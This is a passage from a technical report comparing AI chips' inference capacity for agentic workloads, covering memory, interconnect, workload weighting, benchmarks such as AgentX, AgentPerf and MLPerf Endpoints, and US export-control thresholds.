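| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The H100's fall from 0.4 to 0.04 shows how much an index score can differ from these numbers. A chip with slower arithmetic than the H100 could still score higher if it had much more memory or belonged to a larger linked group. The Ascend 910C, for example, has less 8-bit arithmetic than the H100, but this alone doesn't determine which can serve more agents.

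Google's recent chips raise the same issue on a larger scale. Epoch AI's hardware page, *AI chips*, reports that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. They amounted to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each, which is the same arithmetic score as a GB300. Whether 800,000 TPUs can do the inference work of 800,000 GB300s depends on memory and the links between chips.

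Comparing chips by memory and links as well takes several more specifications per chip than calculating H100-equivalents, which takes only one. Even with that one, Epoch AI has to allow for uncertainty about Huawei's chips, and an error in any of the added specifications can affect the score. For example, with the 550 GB of weights in the table of model sizes, eight chips with 80 GB of memory each have about 11 GB left per chip for caches, but eight chips with 76 GB each would have only about 7 GB. A 5 percent error in memory capacity would thus change the space for caches by more than a third.

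Most AI chips keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, which sits in separate stacks beside the processor. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Groq and Cerebras instead build the memory into the chip. Groq's processor has no high-bandwidth memory, yet it can move data at 150 TB/s, compared with 8 TB/s for the GB300. (Erdil's 2025 paper used 80 TB/s for Groq.) The post concludes that tracking high-bandwidth memory reveals very little about such chips.

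An index could handle chips that keep a model's weights in built-in memory, such as Groq's, by counting the speed of whatever memory holds the weights. It would also have to count capacity, because built-in memory holds far less than separate memory, so a large model needs many processors and a lot of communication between them. Groq's chips have far more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's but far less capacity, so counting only one would skew the comparison.

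### Choosing the workload

A fixed workload makes chips comparable, but their ranking then depends on that workload. For this reason, SemiAnalysis runs two kinds of test on the same hardware. One uses requests of a fixed length, which gives a clean comparison of the chips and their low-level code. The other, AgentX, replays coding sessions, and its results also depend on how much cache the system can hold, how fast it can move caches between machines, and whether it sends each request to a machine that already has the relevant cache.

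SemiAnalysis treats AgentX and the fixed-length tests as serving different purposes. Epoch's agentic workloads have a similar purpose to AgentX. An operator with many short, unrelated requests would learn more from the fixed-length tests. Such requests have small caches, so the GB300's extra memory is less useful unless the operator has enough users to fill it.

### Output speed and rankings

The best chip can also change when only the promised speed changes. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* compares chips on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, using requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The results are output tokens per second per chip, from a snapshot taken in July 2026:

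| Chip | At 75 tokens per second per user | At 100 tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 255 | 117 |
| Nvidia B300 | 247 | 193 |
| AMD MI355X | 91 | 57 |

The B200 is 3 percent ahead of the B300 at the lower speed, but the B300 is about 65 percent ahead at the higher speed. Raising the speed by a third cuts the B200's throughput by more than half and the B300's by 22 percent.

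If these results formed an index with the B200 set to 1, the B300 would score 0.97 or 1.65 depending on the speed target, and the MI355X would score 0.36 or 0.49. These differences partly reflect software, because SemiAnalysis shows the best tested software for each platform. The B200 ran Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, while the B300 ran SGLang, an open-source program. Still, an operator choosing between those two systems as tested would pick the B200 at one speed and the B300 at the other, which a single score could not show.

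Publishing a whole curve avoids the problem. MLCommons took this approach with MLPerf Endpoints, the November 2026 benchmark behind the Vera Rubin results described earlier. It reports performance at many levels of concurrency, so a buyer can look up the point that matches the service they plan to offer. But nobody can add up curves for millions of different chips, and Epoch needs one number per chip to compare total capacity over time.

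Another option is goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every promised limit on waiting time, which Nexithon Technologies recommends to buyers. For example, an operator might promise the first token within 500 milliseconds and each later token within 50 milliseconds, or 20 tokens per second. As the number of simultaneous requests grows, throughput can keep rising after goodput has started to fall, because the system produces more tokens in total but delivers more of them late.

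The Vera Rubin results show why the limit on time to first token matters. With five simultaneous requests, 90 percent received their first token within 196 milliseconds. With 1,536, the average output speed would still meet the 50-millisecond limit, but a tenth of the requests waited more than nine seconds for their first token and would miss the first-token limit. A capacity index based only on output speed would count those requests as served.

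### Combining several workloads

Nexithon Technologies refers to Epoch's agentic workloads in the plural. Any index that covers more than one workload needs a rule for combining them, and the rule can decide which chip ranks higher. Consider two invented chips with these scores in GB300-equivalents:

| | Short chats | Long agent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chip B | 0.4 | 0.3 |

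The simplest rule is a weighted average:

index = w × chat score + (1 − w) × agent score

With equal weights, chip A scores 0.40 and chip B scores 0.35. With weights of 20 percent for chats and 80 percent for agents, chip A scores 0.28 and chip B scores 0.32. Chip B ranks higher whenever the weight on chats is below one third.

Equal weights can refer to either time or work. The average above assumes that each chip spends half its time on each kind of work, but an operator usually has a certain amount of work to finish. Suppose that work would take a GB300 one hour for chats and one hour for agent sessions. Chip A needs 1.7 hours for the chats and 5 for the agent sessions, or 6.7 hours in total. Chip B needs 2.5 and 3.3 hours, or 5.8 in total. Chip B now scores higher with equal weights, because chip A spends so much time on the agent sessions. This way of averaging is called the harmonic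 mean, and it gives scores of 0.30 for chip A and 0.34 for chip B.

The choice of reference chip can also matter. If chip A is the unit, chip B scores 0.67 on chats and 1.5 on agents, an average of 1.08. If chip B is the unit, chip A scores 1.5 on chats and 0.67 on agents, which also averages 1.08, so each chip appears to be 8 percent better than the other. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, rates the chips as equal whichever one is the unit. However, it doesn't correspond to the time that any particular mix of work would take.

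These choices could affect a figure like the factor of 25. Suppose a GB300 scored 1 on each of two agentic workloads, while an H100 scored 0.02 on one and 0.06 on the other. The H100's average score would be 0.04, which makes the GB300 25 times as good. But the GB300 would be 50 times as good on the first workload and about 17 times as good on the second, which averages to about 33. Both calculations are correct, so the size of a headline ratio depends partly on whether one averages the scores before dividing or averages the ratios afterward.

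With only one workload, the problem disappears and the choice of reference chip changes only the scale, but the score then covers less of what chips do in practice. For a world total, the best weights would match the actual mix of requests, which changes over time. Updating the weights would keep the index relevant but make older totals harder to compare with newer ones.

### Modelled and measured performance

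Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, a guide for customers who rent AI chips, describes using a roofline calculation to estimate what the hardware could do and a benchmark to measure how many tokens per second each chip produces with a real model. If the benchmark result falls short of the roofline, Google Cloud takes this as a sign that the software needs more work, such as a different way of dividing the model among the chips. The guide also warns that a benchmark is a snapshot of one model at one scale on one platform.

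Google sells access to its own chips, so it has a reason to emphasise their potential, but the distinction is still useful for reading Epoch's index. A model can cover untested chips and apply the same method to all of them, which suits estimates of world capacity. It can also overestimate a chip's performance when the chip's software does not yet deliver the modelled level.

Even a large error of this kind would leave the GB300 well ahead of the H100. If the calculation overstated the GB300's advantage by a factor of two, the true ratio would still be about 12. The overstatement would have to be tenfold for the true ratio to fall to the chips' ratio in FLOP/s. Comparisons between similar chips are much more sensitive to such errors. A factor of two would erase the GB300's 1.9-fold lead over the B300.

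### Price, power and the rest of the system

The index measures capacity per chip, not capacity per dollar. SemiAnalysis provides an example with GLM 5.3, a model with 744 billion parameters. At 135 tokens per second for each user, the GB300 processes 16,586 tokens per second per chip and the older GB200 processes 14,234. The GB300 processes 17 percent more, but the GB200 is 7 percent cheaper per token. These figures imply that SemiAnalysis assumes a GB300 costs about 25 percent more per hour to run.

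The GB300 has 25 times the H100's agentic capacity, and differences in price or power use could not plausibly offset that. Epoch AI's sales table lists the H100 at $25,000 and 700 watts, so a GB300 would have to cost more than $625,000 before the H100 gave more agentic capacity per dollar, and use more than 17,500 watts before the H100 gave more per watt. A buyer can therefore ignore price and power when asking whether the GB300 is better than the H100 for agentic work, but not when choosing between two recent chips.

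Agents also spend time on work that AI chips don't do. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) presents a benchmark from the University of Edinburgh, its supercomputing centre EPCC and Imperial College London. The benchmark runs tasks at their natural lengths and measures the whole system, because an agent's calls to tools depend on the ordinary processor (CPU). It separates the time spent on the model's computation from the time spent waiting for tools. If an agent spends half its time waiting, even an infinitely fast AI chip could only halve the total task time.

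The TEAS team also declines to rank hardware with a single score, saying "There is no single winner to crown." EPCC describes a map of which hardware suits which purpose, covering chips from Nvidia, AMD, Tenstorrent and Cerebras, with separate results for cost, speed and accuracy. This helps an organisation buying hardware for a known task, but it would not help Epoch add up the world's chips, for which a rough common unit is more useful.

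## Pairs of chips that differ mainly in memory, arithmetic or interconnect

The GB300 improves on the H100 in every specification, so comparing them can't show which improvement matters most. But some pairs of chips differ mainly in one respect. If arithmetic speed determined inference capacity, two chips with the same FLOP/s would serve about the same number of users.

The measurements below come mostly from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, which interpolates between test runs to compare chips at the same output speed. Its throughput figures for agentic work must include input tokens, because SemiAnalysis lists a B300 system serving about 30 requests at 90 tokens per second each, or 2,700 output tokens per second in total, but gives a throughput of 21,708 tokens per second per chip. The figures are therefore useful for comparing chips on the same workload, but not for comparing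 different workloads.

### Memory: the H100 and the H200

The H100 and H200 contain the same processor die. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the die, while the H200 has six stacks of a more advanced type. SemiAnalysis lists 80 GB of memory at 3.35 TB/s for the H100 and 141 GB at 4.8 TB/s for the H200, which gives the H200 1.76 times the capacity and 1.43 times the bandwidth. Both chips come in linked groups of eight.

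Based on FLOP/s alone, the H100 and H200 should be equally fast. If reading from memory were the only limit, the H200 would be 43 percent faster, and early tests came close to this. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new Hopper H200 AI GPU tested* reports that in the 2024 MLPerf 4.0 results, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters ran at 21,806 tokens per second on H100s and 31,712 on H200s, a gain of 45 percent. The H200 was 44 percent faster in the version of the test that limits waiting times.

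Newer tests show a much wider range. SemiAnalysis finds that the H200 has almost no advantage over the H100 for gpt-oss 120B, a fairly small OpenAI model, but a large one for DeepSeek-R1. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200* reports an advantage between these two, and SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B — H100 vs H200* tests a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on agentic coding sessions. The table shows the H200's throughput per chip divided by the H100's, along with the output speed per user in tokens per second.

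| Model | Input and output | Lower speed | Middle speed | Higher speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 1.07 at 90 | 1.11 at 143 | 1.12 at 197 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 1.8 at 38 | 2.1 at 58 | 2.1 at 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 2.4 at 45 | 3.5 at 71 | 4.9 at 97 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | agentic sessions | 3.2 at 86 | 5.1 at 134 | 5.1 at 181 |

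The size of the weights explains much of this pattern. With 4-bit weights, gpt-oss 120B takes up about 60 GB, so a few H100s have plenty of memory left. The H200's lead is even smaller than its advantage in bandwidth, which suggests that arithmetic, communication or software delays also limited both chips.

Qwen 3.5's weights take up about 397 GB in 8 bits. Split across eight chips, they would leave about 30 GB for KV caches on each H100 and about 91 GB on each H200, three times as much. This ratio is close to the 3.2 measured at the lowest speed. For Llama 3.3 70B in 8 bits, the same calculation gives 1.9 for groups of eight chips and 2.4 for pairs, compared with measured ratios of 1.8 to 2.1.

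DeepSeek-R1 is a less clean test of memory, because the H200's extra memory helps partly by keeping the model inside one linked group of chips. The model's weights take up 671 GB in 8 bits, and an H100 server has only 640 GB, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. An operator therefore needs at least two H100 servers, connected by a slower network, while one H200 server has 1,128 GB and can hold the whole model. With 16 H100s and eight H200s, the H200 would have only 1.5 times as much room for caches per chip. The measured lead is much larger and doubles as the promised speed rises, as one would expect if communication between servers were slowing the H100s.

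The H200 did three to five times as much agentic work with Qwen 3.5 as the H100, even though the two chips have the same FLOP/s and count as equal in H100-equivalents. Software may account for some of the differences, since SemiAnalysis compares the best setup tested on each chip and developers may have spent less time tuning the H100 for recent models.

### More memory in newer chips

Nvidia's B200 and B300 also differ in memory, but they are not as well matched because the B300 has about 50 percent more 4-bit arithmetic speed as well as about 50 percent more memory. Even so, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* finds that the two perform similarly after adjusting for cost, although the B300 can reach a higher throughput.

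The rack versions gave a different result in May 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At around 15 to 18 tokens per second per user, the GB300 processed about 10,000 tokens per second per chip, 18 percent more than the GB200's 8,500 or so. At higher speeds per user, the GB300 processed up to 2.83 times as many tokens as the GB200. SemiAnalysis attributes this to a way of dividing prefill and decode among the chips that fits in the GB300's memory but not in the GB200's.

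An extra gigabyte of memory may make room for a few more users, or it may allow a much more efficient arrangement of the whole model. Because its value varies, it is hard to correct H100-equivalents just by multiplying them by a chip's memory capacity.

### Interconnect: the B300 and the GB300

The B300 and the GB300 differ mainly in how many chips are linked together, eight for the B300 and 72 for the GB300. According to SemiAnalysis, the B300 has 268 GB of usable memory and can do 13,500 TFLOP/s at 4-bit precision. The GB300 has 278 GB and 15,000 TFLOP/s, which is 4 percent more memory and 11 percent faster arithmetic. The GB300 also uses slightly more power, at 2.12 kW per chip including the rest of the system. SemiAnalysis's efficiency figures imply about 1.9 kW for the B300.

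Epoch's index puts the GB300 about 90 percent ahead of the B300, according to Nexithon Technologies, but the difference in arithmetic speed would give it a lead of only about 11 percent. Memory capacity explains part of the gap. With the 500 GB model from the earlier example, a GB300 would have about 271 GB of usable memory left for caches, 32 percent more than the B300's 206 GB. The rest would have to come from other effects of the larger group, such as sharing the work of reading weights among more chips and keeping more communication on fast links.

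In February 2026, SemiAnalysis described the second version of InferenceX as the first suite to test both systems across the full range of output speeds. The table below uses its later results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, along with SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B — B300 vs GB300 NVL72* and *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72*. Each ratio is the GB300's throughput per chip divided by the B300's.

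| Model | Input and output | Lower speed | Middle speed | Higher speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | agentic sessions | 4.1 at 90 | 2.9 at 155 | 1.5 at 220 |
| GLM 5.3 | agentic sessions | 1.6 at 148 | 1.4 at 205 | 1.0 at 262 |
| Kimi K2.5 to K2.7 | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 3.6 at 61 | 1.0 at 99 | 1.1 at 136 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 1.9 at 73 | 3.7 at 126 | 0.8 at 178 |

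The geometric mean of the six agentic ratios is 1.9, the same as Epoch's estimate. The match is only weak support, because SemiAnalysis chose the speeds and different speeds would change the mean. The results range from a tie to a fourfold lead, so 1.9 is plausible as a typical value but may be far off for any particular service.

The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show why a larger group of chips can help so much. The model's weights take up about 800 GB in 4 bits. At 90 tokens per second without speculative decoding, a decode step must finish in 11 milliseconds, and a chip with 8 TB/s of bandwidth can read only 89 GB in that time. If the batch used every expert, each of eight B300s would have to read 100 GB of weights, while each of 72 GB300s would have to read 11 GB. The B300 server can still reach 90 tokens per second by serving a small batch, which uses fewer experts, or by producing several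 tokens per step with speculative decoding. In the test, the B300 system served about 30 requests at this speed and the GB300 system about 515, though on more chips.

At the highest speeds, the GB300's lead shrinks or disappears for all four models because the batches are so small that there is little work to share. With DeepSeek V4 Pro at 220 tokens per second, the B300 system handles about four requests and the GB300 system about 11. With so few requests, the chips read only a small part of the model at each step, and fixed delays take up more of the time.

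SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes an extreme case, tests from August 2026 with a single request at a time. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, a server of eight B200s could produce about 3,000 tokens per second with GLM-5. It reached 340 with TileRT, software that runs the whole model as one continuous program to avoid the delay of starting thousands of small ones. The fastest earlier result was 181, on the GB300 rack with conventional software. The difference reflects the software more than the chips, but SemiAnalysis notes that the rack's interconnect does not increase speed when there is only one user.

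Software can also hide the benefit of a larger group when there are many users. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* reports that B200 and B300 servers beat both types of rack on throughput adjusted for cost. It attributes this to the program that assigns requests to chips, rather than to the links. That program's workload grows with the number and length of active conversations. Better software could therefore reverse the result on the same hardware.

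The GB300 rack's measured lead over a B300 server may be too large when the server runs prefill and decode on the same chips. SemiAnalysis usually tests the GB300 with separate chips for each job, and it warns that for such setups it divides input or output throughput by the number of chips in one role instead of by the total. If half the chips did each job, this would double the apparent throughput per chip.

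Still, the previous generation shows a similar advantage. SemiAnalysis found that when running DeepSeek-R1 at 125 tokens per second, the GB200 rack delivered up to 4.4 times the throughput per chip of a B200 server. The rack could spread the model's experts over 32 linked chips, while the server had only eight.

### Arithmetic: the H100 and the H20

The H20, Nvidia's export-compliant chip for China, performs 296 TFLOP/s at 8-bit precision, 15 percent of the H100's speed. But it has more memory than the H100 (96 GB instead of 80 GB) and more memory bandwidth (4.0 TB/s instead of 3.35 TB/s), and its links to other chips are equally fast.

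For a rough calculation of how these differences could affect inference, suppose both chips run a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 8-bit weights, which take up 70 GB. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so its cache grows to about 2.9 GB. The calculation assumes that prefill reaches half of the chip's peak arithmetic speed, as in Erdil's estimate, and that decode reaches the full memory bandwidth. It ignores communication delays.

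Prefill requires about 1.1 quadrillion operations per request. This takes 1.1 seconds on an H100 and 7.6 seconds on an H20, so users of the H20 wait much longer for their first token. During decode, one H100 has room for three requests and one H20 has room for eight. Each step takes about 23 milliseconds on either chip, so each user gets about 43 tokens per second, but the H20 produces 2.7 times as many tokens in total.

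The next table gives the H20's estimated throughput per chip, with the H100's set to 1. It also covers a group of eight chips that share the model, so the weights take up less of each chip's memory.

| Work | One chip | Eight chips sharing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill only | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Decode only | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Whole request, no cached input | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Whole request, 95 percent of input cached | 2.4 | 0.9 |

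These are estimates from specifications, and real systems would fall short of them, but the H20's value clearly depends on how much prefill it has to do. An agent that reuses most of its input needs little prefill. For that work, a group of eight H20s comes close to a group of eight H100s, and a single H20 does far better than a single H100. For requests with long new inputs, the H100 is about four times as fast in a group of eight. An operator with both kinds of chip could use H100s for prefill and H20s for decode.

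A chip with little arithmetic and a lot of memory bandwidth is good at decode only with certain models. The H20 can do 37 operations at 16-bit precision in the time it takes to read one byte. Attention in Llama-3-70B needs about eight operations per byte, so memory bandwidth is the limit, and the H20 runs it 19 percent faster than the H100. Attention in DeepSeek-R1 needs about 240 operations per byte, so arithmetic limits the H20, which runs it at less than a fifth of the H100's speed.

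### Export rules and the choice of measure

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls in the Commerce Department, needs a measure of chip performance to decide which chips require a licence. Its main one is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits

For chips with several number formats, BIS uses the format that gives the highest result. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200 has the same TPP, because the formula leaves out memory.

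The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and at least 600 GB/s of bandwidth to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links.

In October 2023, BIS closed this gap by dropping the interconnect test. The new rule covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips above 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre was high enough. Another limit applied at 2,400 to less dense chips. IFP puts the H100 and H200 almost ten times over the threshold, which matches the 1,600 figure. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit, and the rule did not restrict its memory.

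In December 2024, BIS began to restrict high-bandwidth memory based on its bandwidth per square millimetre. The controls applied to stacks sold separately, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 with memory attached. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government agreed to issue H20 licences that summer.

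The January 2026 rule on exporting chips such as the H200 to China sets limits on both arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse licences for these exports. Under the new rule, it considers applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s, subject to other conditions. The table below applies these limits to several chips.

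| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 96 GB | yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB | yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | 141 GB | yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 6.0 TB/s | 256 GB | yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 TB/s | 180 GB | no |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 8.0 TB/s | 278 GB | no |

This policy's bandwidth limit would exclude chips with modest arithmetic performance and very fast memory, which a TPP limit alone would allow. But neither limit covers memory capacity or the number of chips linked together. A chip with the H200's processor and bandwidth but twice its memory would still qualify. Eight of these chips running Qwen 3.5 would have about 2.5 times as much room for caches as eight H200s.

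The omission also matters when officials count the capacity they have approved. By TPP, 100,000 H200s are equal to 100,000 H100s, but based on SemiAnalysis's agentic tests with Qwen 3.5, they would do the work of roughly 320,000 to 510,000 H100s.

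## Tests on real machines under agentic workloads

Epoch's index is a calculation, which can be checked by running agents on real chips and comparing the results. Several benchmarks released in 2026 do this. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, counts how many agents a system can serve at a set speed. SemiAnalysis and MLCommons publish results over a range of speeds, and a British university team identifies which hardware suits which task.

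### AgentPerf: how many agents fit on a chip

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced AgentPerf on 12 June, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model under test. To create realistic sessions, the firm recorded three other open-weight models fixing problems in public code repositories. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* lists the three as DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5.

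During a test, each simulated agent works through the recorded sessions one request at a time. The sessions have up to 200 turns. Inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of 27,000, and most of each input repeats earlier turns. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* gives the median output as about 150 tokens. After each tool call, the agent pauses for as long as a real tool might take, typically about a second.

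The system has to meet two limits at once. At least three quarters of requests must reach the target output speed, and 95 percent must receive their first token in time. Artificial Analysis based the targets on services that companies already sell:

| Target output speed | Maximum wait for the first token |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 10 seconds |
| 60 tokens per second | 5 seconds |
| 180 tokens per second | 3 seconds |

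To find a system's capacity, Artificial Analysis doubles the number of agents until the system fails to meet a limit, then searches for the highest number that passes. This number is slightly higher than concurrency as Epoch defines it, because some agents are always waiting for a tool. For example, at 30 tokens per second, a 150-token output takes five seconds and the tool call takes about one more, so roughly a sixth of the agents are waiting for a tool at any moment.

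The rules allow the techniques that commercial operators use, such as cache reuse, speculative decoding, and separate chips for prefill and decode. Artificial Analysis checks accuracy so that a system cannot gain speed by giving worse answers. It also keeps the test sessions private, although chip companies receive 500 sample sessions for tuning.

Nvidia published these results for the GB300 and the H200:

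| | GB300 | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 | 41 |
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 | 24 |

The ratio per megawatt is lower because the GB300 uses more power. The figures imply about 940 watts for each GB300 and 540 for each H200. Artificial Analysis counts only the power used by the chip and its memory, not by processors, networking or cooling. SemiAnalysis estimates that the whole GB300 system uses 2.12 kW per chip, in which case a megawatt would support about 27,000 agents instead of 61,400.

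Nvidia gives a target of 30 tokens per second for these results, which is not among the targets Artificial Analysis published at launch. *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 at 20 tokens per second. Multiplying agents per megawatt by the target speed gives about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt at both speeds. In this range, adding agents seems to slow each one down without increasing total output.

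Callahan puts the GB300's lead over the H200 at roughly 20 times at the lower target and 24 at the higher one. The lead thus grows when users expect faster answers, as it does in part of the earlier worked example.

Nvidia submitted the GB300's settings, whereas Artificial Analysis configured the H200 itself and warned that the H200 might have more room for improvement. The same warning applies to AMD's MI355X, which Artificial Analysis also configured. Callahan gives the MI355X 3,551 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second, about one twenty-sixth of the GB300's figure. Yet in SemiAnalysis's tests of the same model two months later, the MI355X was close to Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar. AMD's software for the model was still at an early stage in June, so the launch figure is weak evidence about the chip itself.

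Artificial Analysis has since changed AgentPerf's main measure. It now tests each system at fixed numbers of agents and plots total throughput against output speed, which makes the benchmark more similar in design to AgentX.

### AgentX: recorded sessions and a curve

SemiAnalysis built the AgentX benchmark from its own employees' work with coding agents. Quilici and colleagues describe a program that recorded the requests passing between staff and Claude Code or Codex. The program collected more than 8,000 sessions containing 610 billion tokens, which cost over $3 million to run. The first version of AgentX uses 393 of these sessions.

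To protect the employees' privacy, SemiAnalysis removed the text and kept only its structure. It divided each request into blocks of 64 tokens and gave identical openings the same codes, so the benchmark still records which parts a system could reuse from its cache. Before a test, the software fills the blocks with artificial coding text. This could distort speculative decoding, because artificial text may be unusually easy or hard for a small model to predict. SemiAnalysis therefore fixes the number of accepted predictions at an average it measured on a separate set of coding tasks.

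The sessions are much longer than AgentPerf's, with a median input of 142,000 tokens compared with a mean of 27,000. Epoch used similar lengths for agents, 128,000 and 25,000 tokens, in its May estimate of the world's capacity. The cache per request can therefore differ fivefold between workloads that are both called agentic.

About 44 percent of AgentX's sessions also include subagents, which are separate streams of requests that the main agent starts for a particular task. Subagents often start in bursts and with no cached history, so the system suddenly has a lot of new input to process.

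Each test starts in the middle of the sessions, after a warm-up that fills the cache, and runs for an hour. SemiAnalysis repeats it with different numbers of simultaneous sessions. Each run gives one point on a graph of throughput per chip against output speed per user. SemiAnalysis builds the published curve from the best points, even if they use different settings, and estimates the values between them. The settings mostly follow public recipes for open-source inference software, to which chip companies contribute.

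There is no required speed, so a reader can choose any point on the curve. For the GB300 running DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* lists 82,770 tokens per second per chip at 103 tokens per second per user, but only 6,029 at 234. Throughput per chip falls by 93 percent when the speed for each user slightly more than doubles.

The winner can also change along the curve. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72* (2026) gives these results per chip:

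| Output speed per user | GB200 | GB300 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 tokens per second | 14,234 | 16,586 | GB300 by 17 percent |
| 187 tokens per second | 9,530 | 8,232 | GB200 by 16 percent |

The GB300 has more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic than the GB200, and both come in racks of 72, so the hardware alone is unlikely to explain why the GB200 appeared faster. Different settings, or the estimates between measured points, are more likely explanations. An index based on specifications would put the GB300 ahead at both speeds, which may be right for the chips but wrong for the systems SemiAnalysis tested.

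Output speed also leaves out the wait for the first token. In tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis found that a GB200 and a GB300 setup were much closer in output speed than in first-token delay. The GB300 setup served more sessions at once, which brought more subagents and so more uncached input. Quilici and colleagues expect the 90th-percentile first-token delay to be between 0.2 and 5 seconds in most production systems. They regard delays beyond 5 to 10 seconds as borderline tolerable for an interactive service.

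AgentX also provides a check on the memory calculations in the earlier sections. Quilici and colleagues measured how many tokens of cache fit in fast memory when DeepSeek V4 Pro runs on eight B200s or eight B300s. The weights take up about 100 GB of each chip's memory, which leaves about 80 GB on a B200 and 168 GB on a B300. The B300s should therefore hold 2.1 times as much cache, although they have only about 1.5 times the memory. The measured capacities were 22 million and 43 million tokens, a ratio of just under two.

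The B300s' extra memory helped in practice. With 384 sessions, they found 91 percent of the input in fast memory. With 196 sessions, the B200s found only 73 percent there and had to fetch almost 20 percent from the server's slower main memory.

### MLPerf Endpoints: performance at each level of load

MLCommons released a demonstration version of MLPerf Endpoints in March 2026. The benchmark sends requests through an API, the interface a customer's software would use, so it measures the complete service. The first results covered models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss 120B on nearly a dozen systems, and submitters included AMD, Intel, Google, Krai and Nvidia (MLCommons, 2026).

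Version 1.0, from November, includes long sessions of coding and office work. Nvidia (2026) reports that the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the model's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th. The benchmark checks the model's tool calls against reference answers. In a separate test, the model fixes real software problems, to check that faster serving hasn't reduced the model's quality.

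MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* plots throughput, waiting time and speed per user against the number of simultaneous requests. The Vera Rubin results quoted at the start show why all of these are needed. Going from five requests to 1,536 raised total throughput 61-fold, to 48,929 tokens per second, but cut each user's speed from 161 to 32 tokens per second.

An agent that takes 100 steps and writes 444 tokens at each, the median output length in AgentX, would spend about four and a half minutes writing at 161 tokens per second and 23 minutes at 32 tokens per second. An operator running jobs overnight might accept the slower speed, but a programmer waiting for the answer probably would not.

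Nvidia reports another Vera Rubin result, using Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. With 1,024 requests, 32 chips produced 41,414 tokens per second, and 90 percent of first tokens arrived within 4.7 seconds. Throughput peaked in the run with 1,536 requests. If that run used the same setup, 50 percent more requests raised throughput by only 18 percent and roughly doubled the 90th-percentile wait for the first token, to more than nine seconds.

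These speeds per user are approximate because they are the total divided by the number of requests. For the run with 1,024 requests, this gives 40 tokens per second, while the benchmark's own average is 50.

CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported 441,740 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 on an earlier version of the benchmark (CoreWeave, 2026), about nine times the Vera Rubin peak. But the system was serving 16,384 requests at once, so each received only about 27 tokens per second, and DeepSeek-R1 is much smaller than the model in the Vera Rubin test. Using either total to compare chips requires knowing the model, the number of chips and the load.

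Nvidia uses the benchmark to compare Vera Rubin with the GB300. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports a gain of more than tenfold in throughput per watt. The underlying results, which Nvidia retrieved on 9 November, are for Kimi K3 at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 | |
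| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 | |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 | 19 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 | 28 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 | 11 |

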